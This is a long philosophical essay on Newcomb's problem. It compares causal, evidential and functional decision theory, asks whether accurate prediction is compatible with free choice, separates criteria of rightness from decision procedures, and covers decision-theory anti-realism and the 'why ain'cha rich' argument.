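The same point applies to a sorted version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program has watched people for years and can predict very accurately who will cooperate and who will defect. It groups cooperators together and defectors together. Each member then cooperates or defects without talking to the others. If everyone in a group cooperates, each gets $100. If only some do, the cooperators get nothing and the defectors get $200 each. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything.

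Groups of cooperators do better, but a free agent could have cooperated for years and still defect today. Defecting raises its payoff from $100 to $200 if the others cooperate, and if they defect it gets nothing either way. So a free agent should defect, and by the same reasoning it should take both of Newcomb's boxes. An agent that isn't free can only hope to find that it is a one-boxer. On this view, an agent that is unsure whether it is free should also two-box, because its decision matters only if it is free. The argument allows that an agent should bind itself to one-boxing at time 0 if it can. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes binding as turning the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides.

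Similar doubts have a long history. J. L. Mackie wrote that the situation "simply cannot occur". *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes him to support its advice that anyone who seems to be in Newcomb's problem should think again. Late in his life, Richard Jeffrey, whose work is the usual source for EDT, stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Slezak, 2005) reports that Jeffrey compared it to Escher's staircase, which climbs without a break back to where it began. Slezak sees the predictor as a kind of mirror, because an agent trying to work out what the predictor will have done has to work out the very decision it is trying to make.

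### Freedom and accuracy

Some versions of Newcomb's problem lack the kind of predictor the argument needs. Neal's staged predictor, for example, could be about 77 percent accurate, but any participant could defeat it by tossing a coin to make her choice, and it would then be right about her half the time. It does well only because most people don't try to defeat it. By the argument's own test, these participants choose freely, so we can still ask what they should choose.

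Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, show exactly where this kind of freedom conflicts with accurate prediction. They imagine two players, Fearful and Realist. Let y be the player's choice and g the forecast. There are two ways to break down the joint probability of the two:

- Fearful: P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
- Realist: P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Fearful thinks that the player sets P(y), the probability of each choice y, while the predictor sets P(g | y), which measures how well its forecast g matches the choice. If they match well, Fearful should one-box. Realist thinks that the predictor sets P(g) and that the player can set the probabilities of its own choices independently of the forecast. P(y | g) is then the same for either forecast, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever P(g) is.

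These assumptions are incompatible. Suppose the choice is independent of the forecast, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability p. It is then right about two-boxers with probability p and about one-boxers with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so it cannot be right more than half the time about both groups. Neal's predictors easily exceed this limit. The assumptions are compatible only if the player is certain to choose one way, since a choice that never varies cannot be correlated with anything. The conflict is the same at 51 percent accuracy as at 100 percent, so Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction a red herring. They conclude that Newcomb's question is badly posed, and that it has one correct answer once we specify which game the agent is playing.

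Since time plays no part in the mathematics, they also consider a "predictor" that guesses after the choice. In this version, Fearful worries that the predictor may have seen his choice, while Realist assumes he can hide his completely, which looks rash. According to Benford, who had worked with William Newcomb, Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no use in fighting a godlike being.

A two-boxer doesn't have to be Realist. On CDT's account, choices and forecasts are correlated because the agent's procedure at time 0 influences both. A model that includes this earlier cause can have both accurate forecasts and a choice that doesn't affect what is in the boxes, without contradiction. Wolpert and Benford's model leaves the cause out because it has only two variables. Their proof does count against anyone who wants both an accurate predictor and a choice wholly independent of the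 forecast, but whether "should" requires that much independence is a separate question.

### Deciding what one is certain to do

"Should" plausibly implies "can", since it would be odd to say that somebody should lift a house. But "can" has more than one meaning. A contestant whose injured arm keeps her from reaching the visible $1,000 will not get it whatever she decides. A healthy contestant whom the predictor expects to one-box would get it if she decided to take it. She may be unable to take it only in the sense that the past and the laws of nature, exactly as they are, lead to her leaving it. "Compatibilists", who think freedom is compatible with determinism, say that the ability to act on one's decision is enough. The argument against choice works only if "should" implies "can" in the more demanding sense, and the argument doesn't show that it does.

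Mullen (2018) proposes that an agent's options are typically the decisions it is certain it can make. If so, an accurate forecast removes an option only by making the agent doubt that it can decide otherwise.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that an agent can seriously decide what to do even when it is certain what it will do, because predicting and deciding answer different questions. A player who asks "Will I lose this match?" needs evidence, such as how well her opponent plays, and anyone could ask the same question about any player. When she asks "Shall I lose this match?", she is considering the reasons for losing it, and only she can settle the question. She still has to answer this second question however much evidence she collects on the first.

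Hieronymi also distinguishes whether an outcome is certain from whether a person can influence it. A genetic condition might have a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, so there is no point in deciding about it even though the outcome is uncertain. A person can also be confident of an outcome that is still hers to decide. Suppose a trusted friend tells a woman that she will adopt a child. The woman believes her friend but hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. As she comes to see them, she grows more confident in the prediction, and she doesn't have to forget it in order to decide.

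The same distinction applies at time 2. Even if the agent is certain that it will one-box, its act still depends on its decision, so it can sensibly ask whether to one-box. The two sides still disagree about the answer because they disagree about whether a merely statistical link between the act and the contents of the box is a reason to one-box.

Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, answers Jeffrey differently. According to Joyce, Jeffrey thought that agents in these problems know too much about the correlation to regard their choices as free causes of what happens. Joyce replies that an agent's beliefs about its own next act are closely tied to that act's immediate causes. When the agent makes up its mind, it creates new evidence about what it will do, and this evidence can outweigh any past correlation. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and that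 they count against EDT.

If the predictor announces its forecast, an agent that always does the opposite will make every forecast false. A very simple machine could do this by taking two boxes on hearing "one" and one box on hearing "two". Someone who knew how the machine worked could still predict it perfectly, as long as they didn't announce the forecast. So neither defying announced forecasts nor being predictable in secret is good evidence about whether an agent chooses freely.

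Announcing the prediction also changes the problem. If the agent believes the announcement, it knows what the opaque box contains, so EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The same is true in the transparent version. If the agent follows either theory, "two boxes" is the only forecast the predictor can announce to it and get right.

Hieronymi discusses Oedipus, who hears from an oracle that he will kill his father. He has strong reasons to believe the oracle but also strong reasons not to kill his father, and she thinks the best he can do may be to resist anyway. By contrast, she thinks a habitual procrastinator who is invited to write a review and expects to fail should decline, because the forecast is based on his own weakness and other people would suffer the consequences.

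### Acts the agent will not perform

A "could/would/should agent" lists the acts it could perform, estimates what would happen if it performed each one, and picks the act with the best estimated outcome as the one it should perform. People and chess programs often work this way. Rivers reach the sea and thermostats keep rooms warm without considering alternatives.

A deterministic agent "could" perform an act, and the act belongs on its list of options, if the agent would perform it after rating it best. This is close to the compatibilist's sense of "can". In this sense, a chess program could make any legal move.

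The word "would" is harder to explain. Suppose an agent's program and information lead it to take one box. To reach that choice, it must first work out what would happen if it took both, even though it won't take both. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so if the agent combined "I take both boxes" with a complete description of itself, it could derive that it wins a billion dollars. In practice the agent doesn't know its choice until it has finished deliberating, so it may never meet the contradiction. But it still needs a rule for which facts to keep and which to set aside when it imagines an act. In chess, the rules of the game and the assumption that the opponent will reply well are enough, but there is no agreed equivalent for Newcomb's problem.

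Each decision theory has its own rule for working out what "would" happen if the agent did something else. EDT updates the agent's beliefs as if it had learned of the act. CDT changes the act and holds fixed the facts that the act doesn't cause. FDT changes the output of the agent's decision function wherever that function is computed. In a causal diagram, one could make the change at the act, at the agent's inner workings or at the output of its algorithm. The dispute about what the agent should do is largely about which rule to use, and it arises even if everyone agrees that the agent is deterministic.

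The agent has to compare the acts, because it cannot settle its choice by predicting it and then doing as predicted. If it did whatever it expected to do, its expectation would come true whichever act it expected. A calculator with the instruction "for 2 + 2, print whatever you print" would be in the same position, since every answer would satisfy the instruction.

### If the past fixes the act

Determinism might still affect which act is rational. The philosopher Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks it does. He starts with a bet that Arif Ahmed devised. An agent is certain that determinism is true and must decide whether to raise its arm. Let P be the proposition that the past and the laws of nature make it inevitable that the agent does not raise its arm.

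| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Don't raise arm | win $1 | lose $10 |

The agent cannot influence the past or the laws, so standard CDT treats the truth of P as settled and recommends raising the arm, which is better by $9 in each column. But the agent knows that if it raises its arm, P is false and it loses $1, and that if it doesn't, P is true and it wins $1. It therefore knows that it cannot reach the top-left and bottom-right cells. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that it should keep its arm down.

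Kment proposes that an agent should hold fixed whatever its decision does not causally affect, and assess each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. This method gives the same values as EDT if the agent is certain that those facts settle which act it performs, and the same values as CDT if the agent is certain that they don't. If the agent is unsure, the method gives a weighted average of the two. On this view, an agent that firmly believes in determinism should one-box, and one that firmly rejects it should two-box.

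Even a small credence in determinism is enough to favour one-boxing. Suppose that the predictor is 99 percent accurate and the agent thinks itself equally likely to choose either act, and that both hold whether or not the past settles the choice. If d is the agent's credence that the past settles it, the formula gives EDT's values a weight of d/(2 − d), and one-boxing has the higher value once d exceeds about 0.002, or 0.2 percent.

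Kment discusses an awkward consequence of his proposal. If an agent is certain that the past gives one of the two acts a 99.99 percent chance without guaranteeing it, one-boxing is worth $500,000 to the agent and two-boxing $501,000. If the agent becomes certain that the past guarantees one of them, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment accepts the jump. When the past leaves both acts possible, the agent learns nothing by assuming that an act is possible, but when the past allows only one, that assumption implies that the agent will do the act.

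That explains the jump, but it may not make it easier to believe. The proposal also implies that believers in determinism should agree with EDT in the smoking lesion problem and not smoke, unless the tickle defence works. Most people think this verdict is wrong. Anyone who finds it worse than CDT's verdict about the arm has reason to look for a different repair.

Kment gives a more damaging counterexample to the advice to act as if one were free. According to the argument against choice, an agent unsure whether it is free should two-box, because its decision matters only if it is free. In 2016 Joyce defended the related rule that an agent should compare its options on the assumption that the past does not settle its act, because if the past does settle it, the agent faces no real choice. Kment applies this reasoning to a bet on determinism. Betting that determinism is true wins $1,000,000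 if it is and nothing if it isn't. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it isn't. An agent that is almost certain of determinism, but ignores the case in which it is true, will bet against it and almost certainly lose $1,000,000 for the chance of winning $1.

An outcome can depend on a decision even if the past settles that decision. According to the ancient "idle argument", there is no point in calling a doctor if you are fated to recover from an illness. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that you might be fated to recover by calling one. Kment similarly argues that the past might settle an act by settling that the agent genuinely decides to do it.

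### Picking an act or picking an algorithm

Some defenders of FDT and UDT take the comparison with calculators further. The sum 71 + 12 determines that every working calculator shows 83. They say the agent is an algorithm, and its result similarly determines both what the agent does and what an accurate predictor predicted. The prediction came first, but it was accurate because it matched the result of the agent's reasoning. The agent still makes the decision even if determinism is true, because the agent's deliberation produces it. A person whose mind ran on a computer would still have to think about the boxes to reach a decision.

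In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of the agent as an algorithm that acts through its instances, rather than as one instance that controls the others. His reason is that the agent's policy can affect which instances exist. For example, a man might decide to have children only if he predicts that his grandchildren would one-box. If his prediction is accurate, a grandchild who would take both boxes will never be born.

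*Decisions are not about changing the world* gives a more passive picture of choice in a world without metaphysical free will. It compares a person to a passenger who updates a map as new landscape comes into view. On this account, what feels like choosing is learning which possible world one lives in. This suits EDT, which ranks acts by how good the news of doing them would be, but it fits poorly with the calculator reply, in which the agent is the algorithm that produces the result and doesn't just learn it.

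Critics object that nobody debates whether a calculator should show 83 or 84. They also think the reply replaces the original question, "Which of these options should I pick now?", with a different one, "Which algorithm would I prefer to implement?" Everyone agrees that it is better to be a one-boxing algorithm when the predictor examines you. But choosing to be one amounts to committing before time 1, which the problem doesn't offer as an option. Someone who reaches time 2 as a two-boxer cannot go back and become an FDT agent.

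Defenders answer that the agent is already running an algorithm, not picking one, and that this algorithm chooses between one box and two. This is a fair answer to the objection that nothing is left to decide. It gives less support to one-boxing, partly because it requires a predictor that works out the same result as the agent, and a predictor that relies on height and schooling does not. The comparison with arithmetic also assumes a standard that is missing here. A calculator that shows 84 is broken because the rules of addition determine what it should show. An agent that takes both boxes has made a mistake only if one-boxing was the right answer, and a causal decision theorist can deny that it was while accepting everything the defenders say about algorithms.

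## Does "should" assess the act or the procedure behind it?

Whether one-boxing is right may depend on whether we are judging the act or the procedure behind it. Some people accept that a good enough predictor leaves the agent unable to choose between one box and two at time 2, but they still find Newcomb's problem worth studying. They think the agent may still be able to choose what kind of agent to be at time 0, by choosing which algorithm to use. Even a perfect predictor doesn't interfere with that choice, because it hasn't made its forecast yet.

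The distinction is useful even if the agent can still choose at time 2. Causal decision theorists seem to contradict themselves when they advise an agent to become a one-boxer before the prediction but to take both boxes after it. The advice is consistent if the first part is about a way of deciding and the second is about an act. Moral philosophers had a similar problem with utilitarianism, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

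### Standards and methods

Act utilitarians hold that an act is right if no alternative would produce more total wellbeing. Critics objected that nobody could live by this. People rarely have time to work out all the consequences of their acts, they make mistakes when they try, and their friends may not trust someone who would break a promise whenever it seemed likely to do more good. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales replied that these critics had confused an account of what makes acts right, now called a criterion of rightness, with a method for finding the right act, now called a decision procedure. A utilitarian can accept the criterion and follow whatever procedure leads to the best results, which may be a few simple rules about honesty and promises.

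Peter Railton described a harder case in 1984. Juan and his wife Linda live in different cities. One week she seems low, so he pays for an extra trip to see her, although the money could have gone to a charity that digs wells in a drought-stricken village. By the utilitarian criterion, the trip may be wrong. But a man who could put such calculations ahead of his wife might do less good over his whole life. So Juan may have the best character available to him and still act wrongly, even knowingly. Similarly, a one-boxer who took the causal decision theorist's advice acquired the best disposition she could at time 0, and it leads her to do what CDT counts as a mistake at time 2.

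MacAskill uses chess to explain the distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The winner is the player who checkmates the other's king, but someone who relied on that standard alone would play badly. Good players also follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early, and nobody thinks this rule is a rival definition of winning.

Ben Garfinkel's *Realism and Rationality* (2019) applies the distinction to decision theory. Most philosophers understand CDT as a claim about which choices are rational, which is different from an agent programmed to make only those choices. Once we have settled on a measure, we can ask how well the agent performs, but it makes no sense to ask this about the claim. Accepting the claim also doesn't commit anyone to building the agent. Building an agent is itself an act, so according to CDT, the rational choice is to build whichever agent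 is expected to have the best effects. In a world full of Newcomb's problems, that agent would one-box.

Garfinkel also describes a case in which no agent could do everything CDT recommends. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that brain surgery at time 0 would ensure that the agent one-boxes. CDT recommends having the surgery at time 0 and taking both boxes at time 2. By CDT's standard, an agent that refuses the surgery chooses wrongly at time 0, and an agent that has it will choose wrongly at time 2, provided that two-boxing still counts as one of its options.

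### What "should" can assess, and when

We can judge at least four things in Newcomb's problem. The first is the act of taking one box or both at time 2. The second is the agent's policy, which also covers what it would do in situations that never arise. The third is the agent's disposition, a tendency it actually has and that a predictor can detect before the agent acts on it. The fourth is the algorithm that leads to the choice.

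A good disposition can lead to a bad act, so an agent can sometimes do better by failing to act on it. Imagine a woman with a firm disposition to one-box who absent-mindedly picks up both boxes. The predictor has probably filled the opaque box, so she probably leaves with $1,001,000, the largest amount available. By CDT's standard, she had the best disposition and then did the best thing by accident. An algorithm can also differ in value from the policy it implements. Two algorithms might make the same choice in every situation, but one might take a second to run and the other a week.

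The answer also depends on when we ask, even if the question is always about a disposition. Suppose that the predictor is 99 percent accurate because it examines agents' dispositions. Before the examination, a disposition to one-box has an expected payoff of $990,000, compared with $11,000 for a disposition to two-box. CDT counts the whole difference, because the disposition causes the prediction. After the examination, a new disposition can't affect the boxes, and an agent that becomes a one-boxer then will lose $1,000 by doing so. So CDT recommends becoming a one-boxer before the examination but not after it.

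The answer also depends on what the person judging knows. MacAskill considers which theory he would want his child to follow if long-dead predictors had filled the boxes. If he didn't know what the boxes contained, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT, presumably because she would then get $1,000 more whatever he had seen inside.

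The table gives each theory's answer when the predictor models the agent's reasoning. The last column uses a further criterion, under which an act is rational if the best lifelong procedure would have chosen it. That procedure is the one with the highest expected value if the agent follows it consistently throughout its life, assuming accurate predictors are common enough in that life to matter.

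| What we are judging | CDT | EDT | FDT | Best lifelong procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to acquire at time 0 | one-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| Disposition to acquire between times 1 and 2 | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| Act at time 2 | two-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
| Policy to adopt at time 0 for the transparent problem | one-box | one-box | one-box | one-box |
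| Act in the transparent problem, on seeing both boxes full | two-box | two-box | one-box | one-box |

Everyone agrees about what to become or adopt at time 0, so much of the apparent conflict between "one-boxers do better" and "two-boxing is rational" goes away once we say what we are judging and when. But CDT and EDT still disagree about the same act at the same time, so that disagreement doesn't come from confusing acts with procedures.

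### Direct and indirect assessment

A theory assesses something directly if it judges the thing by its own consequences, and indirectly if it judges the thing by whether it conforms to something else that has good consequences. MacAskill's example is Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism, which assesses sets of rules directly, by their consequences, and acts indirectly, by whether they conform to the best rules. On this view, an act can be right even if another act would have done more good.

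CDT and EDT assess acts directly but calculate an act's expected results differently. The criterion in the last column of the table assesses procedures directly and acts indirectly. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a similar view in 1986. He held that a disposition is rational if no alternative would give the agent higher expected utility, and that acts expressing a rational disposition are rational.

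Indirect theories face an old objection. In 1956 J. J. C. Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship", because they follow a rule for its good results even when they know that breaking it would have better ones. A two-boxer can similarly object that if the one-boxing procedure is good only because it earns money, the agent has no reason to stick to it at time 2, when departing from it earns $1,000 more.

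One answer is that the predictor has already accounted for possible departures. A procedure that one-boxes until time 2 and then takes both boxes is a two-boxing procedure, so the predictor will leave the opaque box empty. This is a good reason not to adopt such a procedure at time 0, but it is less clear that it gives an agent at time 2 a reason to take only one box, because the predictor has finished by then. An indirect theory needs the further premise that a procedure's value carries over to each act it produces.

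### Is FDT a rival to CDT?

It isn't obvious whether FDT assesses acts directly, indirectly or not at all. MacAskill points out that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes measure success by how much FDT agents earn, sometimes by the average payoff if an agent faced one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes by what an agent would get in other possible worlds. He thinks they mostly want the theory that would produce the most utility over an agent's life. If so, they are looking for the best decision procedure, while CDT and EDT are criteria for assessing acts. FDT is then "not playing the same game", and he finds it odd to compare the three theories as rivals.

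MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best decision procedure, because which procedure is best depends on what the world is like. For example, FDT would be a bad procedure to follow in a world where its followers were burned at the stake. In any world like ours, no brain could finish the calculations needed to apply CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment. MacAskill says he follows none of them and relies on rough rules instead.

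Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on MacAskill's essay, proposes a more exact measure. A theory does well if the policies it recommends have the highest expected utility under the beliefs that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose you expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then taste both and prefer hummus. You should still choose avocado according to your earlier beliefs, which MacAskill considers absurd.

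Demski replies that this misunderstands what a policy is. If you were 70 percent confident of preferring avocado, the policy "choose avocado" would get you the sandwich you prefer 70 percent of the time, but the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" would get it every time. So the policy that looked best in advance tells you to choose hummus if you turn out to prefer it. Demski's reply works for sandwiches because nobody is predicting the choice. Judging policies in advance gives unusual advice only when what the agent would do in one situation affects what it gets in another, as it does in the transparent problem.

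Defenders of FDT also deny that they have changed the subject. They say FDT includes a criterion of rightness because it specifies which output is correct but not how to compute it, which is why the theory is called "functional" and not "algorithmic". They add that causal decision theorists write down procedures too, as James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius did to deal with problems in which each act looks worse as the agent becomes more inclined to do it. They also argue that philosophers have long criticised theories for their results, as in the objection that EDT makes people give up smoking for nothing.

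Another commenter on MacAskill's essay states such a criterion using only causal ideas: the right act is the one an agent would choose if we built it as CDT recommends. CDT recommends building an agent that one-boxes, so one-boxing is right by this criterion.

I think the defenders are right that FDT is meant to be a criterion of rational action, since Yudkowsky and Soares tell an agent standing in front of the boxes what to do. FDT therefore competes with CDT. But this makes it harder to defend FDT by pointing out how well its followers do, because a causal decision theorist can agree that FDT is an excellent procedure to have at time 0 and still deny that this makes one-boxing the rational act.

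### Judging everything by one standard

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT without accepting it. Under what he calls global expected utility theory, the right act is the one that maximises expected utility, and the same standard applies to characters, rules and anything else we judge. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility as CDT does.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the other player would use the money badly, global CDT implies that defecting is the right act. It also implies that a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, if you will play often or if other people can tell what you are like. MacAskill doesn't think we should call this "rational irrationality", because only the act of cooperating is irrational and only the disposition that leads to it is rational, so no single thing is both.

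Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, objects that global CDT fails in situations the agent didn't anticipate. In a "counterfactual mugging", for example, a predictor asks an agent that has lost a coin toss to pay. If the agent had won, the predictor would have rewarded it only if the predictor expected it to pay after losing. Suppose the agent first hears of the game after losing and will never play again. Neither paying nor acquiring a disposition to pay causes anything good, so global CDT recommends neither, although an agent that had thought of the game in advance would have wanted to be a payer. MacAskill might reply that this is the correct answer for someone who didn't think of it in time. That reply would not satisfy anyone who thinks the best policy should bind agents whether or not they have considered it.

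Demski objects to the list of things we can judge, and suggests adding "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". If the predictor runs the agent's algorithm, changing the algorithm's output would change both the prediction and the choice. The best output in Newcomb's problem is then "one box", even by causal standards. So under global CDT, two-boxing is the best act and one-boxing is the best output. But the agent's act at time 2 is the algorithm's output, so the agent can't follow both verdicts.

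A causal decision theorist can answer that the agent at time 2 controls only what it does here and now, not what the algorithm outputs everywhere it runs. That may be right, but FDT's defenders dispute this claim about what the agent controls, and separating acts from outputs doesn't settle the dispute. Demski also thinks that the levels ought to agree, so that the best procedures follow the best policies, which in turn take the best acts. MacAskill sees no need for the levels to agree, and utilitarians have long accepted that following the procedure a criterion recommends may sometimes violate that criterion.

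### How much of the dispute is about words?

In the interview published as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, separates the choice between CDT and EDT from the question of whether an agent should be "updateless", as UDT recommends. He calls only the disagreement over updatelessness largely semantic, meaning that it arises mostly because people use "should" for different things. To that extent, they could stop disagreeing once they noticed.

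Christiano thinks that people who want to build machines and people who study rational choice have different projects. Builders want to know what a machine should treat as "right", and he expects causal decision theorists to agree that a machine shouldn't use CDT, because using it would have bad consequences. He also thinks most causal decision theorists would want to stop doing what they call the right thing if they could. On his view, the two groups agree about the facts but differ over which questions are interesting and how to use the word "right".

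To test this, we can drop the disputed word and call an act "act-best" if it has the best expected results given what the agent now knows, and "policy-best" if it belongs to the policy that looked best in advance. In the transparent problem, both sides can agree that taking two full boxes is act-best and that taking only one is policy-best. They still disagree about someone who sees two full boxes, cares only about money and never made any commitment. FDT's defenders think the fact that one-boxing is policy-best gives her a reason to leave $1,000 behind, and causal decision theorists think it doesn't.

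The difference could also affect how people act. If we could copy people's minds, a committed causal decision theorist might defect against her own copy, while a follower of FDT would cooperate. Some of this difference in behavior would reflect different beliefs about the facts. Christiano, for example, takes seriously the possibility that, at the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker, he exists only in the driver's imagination as she decides whether to rescue him.

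Schmied suggests splitting decision theory, which would cover which acts are rational, from a separate "commitment theory", which would cover what it would have been good to commit to. People would then resolve now to act on those commitments. He thinks this would give the same practical advice as FDT without the claim that strange acts are rational, although it isn't the view he prefers. A reader of Schmied's post objected that he gives up on the meaning of "rational" before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account of it.

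Schmied's proposal makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it needs to explain why an agent should keep the commitment at time 2. He describes the motive as something like loyalty to one's past self. If an agent values that loyalty enough, the payoffs have changed, and CDT can recommend one-boxing too. If it doesn't, and nothing forces it to keep the commitment, the original disagreement remains.

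### Is there a correct theory?

The woman in front of the two full boxes may be asking a question that has no answer. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that there is no fact about which decision theory is best. It compares the debate between CDT and EDT to a debate about programming languages rather than one about the chemical structure of benzene. Comparing the theories' outcomes doesn't settle which is better, because "leads to better outcomes" could mean at least eight different things, and which theory does better depends on the meaning chosen.

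For example, imagine that a miracle at time 2 makes a programmed one-boxer take both boxes. She probably gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so CDT does better. If we compare people who actually take one box with people who actually take two, EDT does better. If the miracle changes the agent's program before the predictor examines it, one-boxing also does better. We could also compare agents who consciously apply each theory, or programmers who believe in it, and the result might depend on whether any demons punish people for their beliefs about decision theory. According to this argument, once we have chosen one of these comparisons, there is nothing left to debate.

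Garfinkel makes a similar point about algorithms. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each. If only one of the two cooperators had been born a defector, that player would have got $1,000 more. If both had been, each would have got $999,000 less. Whether defecting is the better algorithm depends on which of these changes we imagine.

A commenter on *Decision Theory Anti-realism* is less pessimistic and compares decision theory to chemistry. Cooks, metalworkers and alchemists had different ways of thinking about materials before anyone knew about elements and molecules, and it might have seemed that none was best. Then chemists found a much better one. The commenter thinks decision theory has already made similar advances, such as probability theory and utility theory, and that more will come. But such advances would show only that some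 theories are more useful than others, which an anti-realist can accept as long as we say what the theories are useful for.

Garfinkel replies that anti-realism has more serious implications than its supporters notice. He uses "realism" for the view that there are some things we should do or think, and "anti-realism" for the view that there aren't. If anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct, including FDT. He compares people who reject realism but argue that CDT is mistaken to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one. He adds that if anti-realism is true, it can't be true that we should believe it.

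He also borrows an argument from Derek Parfit against defining "should" in terms of ordinary facts. A dying man who cares only about pleasure and pain is offered a year of certain torture in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. The lollipop makes the expected value very slightly positive. One theorist says that he should accept, and another, who thinks it reasonable to avoid risk, says that he shouldn't. They seem to have a real disagreement, but if "should" just meant "has the highest expected value", the first theorist would be stating a tautology and the second would be making an obvious mistake.

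The same argument applies to Newcomb's problem. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* accepts that CDT is best by definition if we treat choices as small miracles, and concludes that the dispute was empty. Garfinkel would conclude that the definition has left out what people were disagreeing about. I don't think either argument refutes the other. Most people who think about the boxes seem to themselves to be looking for an answer, but Garfinkel admits that this impression could be wrong. He doesn't quite call himself a realist. He knows of no convincing explanation for why evolution would have given us accurate intuitions about what we should do.

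A commenter on Garfinkel's post thinks we can give up realism and keep talking as we do. A physicist who denies absolute simultaneity can still say that two things happened at the same time, and we know roughly what she means. Likewise, "you should one-box" might be shorthand for a claim about the results of one-boxing, together with an assumption that the listener wants them. This reading works well when everyone wants to know about the same results, but less well in Newcomb's problem, because the two sides agree about what one-boxers and two-boxers earn and still disagree about what to do.

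One can also be a realist without thinking that a single formula is correct in every problem, a position Spencer (2019) defends in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*. He first separates what is best in fact from what is rational given the agent's information. Suppose you can take one of three boxes. You know that the middle box contains $9 and that one of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other nothing, but you don't know which. The box with $10 is the best choice in fact, but the rational choice is the middle one, even though you know it isn't the best.

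Spencer then argues that what makes a choice rational can differ between problems. In one of his examples, an envelope contains $40 and two boxes contain $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expects you to take one box, it puts all $100 in the other. If it expects you to take the envelope, it puts $50 in each box. Whatever you believe about the boxes, their expected values under CDT add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and CDT never recommends the envelope. But as soon as you decide on a box, you have strong evidence that it is empty. Spencer thinks you should take the envelope.

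Spencer's explanation is that a quantity can make a choice rational only if it can guide you. CDT's expected value can't guide you here, because no option still has the highest expected value once you have chosen it. On his view, you should then use the best quantity that can guide you. He finds it by holding fixed less and less of the past until some option remains best after you choose it. In the envelope case, that means holding fixed only what happened before the prediction, which makes the envelope the best option.

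If we did the same in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing would rank higher. But Spencer never goes back that far, because two-boxing has the highest expected value under CDT both before and after the agent decides on it. CDT's quantity can therefore guide the agent, so two-boxing is rational. His pluralism is about which quantity matters in which problem, and it doesn't make one-boxing rational in some other sense.

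Spencer's theory also blurs the line between criterion and procedure, since what counts as rational depends partly on what an agent could use to decide. But it is unlikely to persuade a one-boxer. Spencer ranks the quantities that could guide an agent by CDT's expected value for the choices they favour. By that measure, no other quantity can rank above the one CDT uses when that one is available to the agent. He challenges supporters of EDT to find a plausible measure that favours EDT's quantity. They might reply that his measure already assumes that an agent at time 2 should treat the contents of the boxes as settled.

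## Does the greater wealth of one-boxers show that one should take one box?

One-boxers often leave the theory aside and point to the money. Agents who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, and agents who take both usually leave with $1,000. Decision theorists call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" It runs like this:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box predictably end up richer than agents who take both.
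2. These agents want only money.
3. If agents who choose one way predictably get more of what they want than agents who choose another way, the first way is the rational one.
4. So it is rational to take one box.

Premise 1 follows from the predictor's accuracy, and premise 2 is part of the problem's setup, so two-boxers deny premise 3. They agree that a rational choice aims at what the agent wants. But they compare what an agent got with what the same agent would have got by choosing differently, and every one-boxer would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Defenders of EDT accept premise 3 as long as the agents had the same evidence when they chose. Defenders of FDT apply it more widely and mainly exclude problems that reward agents for the theory they follow.

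Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, notes that if premise 3 just means that agents should maximise their expected return, it assumes what one-boxers want to prove, because the expected return of an act is its value under EDT. He thinks the argument works better as an inference from one-boxers' greater wealth to its best explanation, namely that they choose better.

Wells then offers a different explanation. Suppose an observer looks at each contestant the day before and puts the million in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes, and that blue-eyed people tend to take one box while others tend to take both. The one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eyes, and each of them wastes $1,000. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan, some neural property has the same role as blue eyes. A one-boxer can object that eye colour doesn't affect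 how people choose, whereas the neural property may be part of what makes them take one box. That is a real difference, but by time 2 the agent cannot change the scan's result, just as it cannot change its eye colour.

### The two-boxers' reply

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the usual reply in 1978, which is that irrational people will do well if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards those they expect to be irrational. David Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone chooses.

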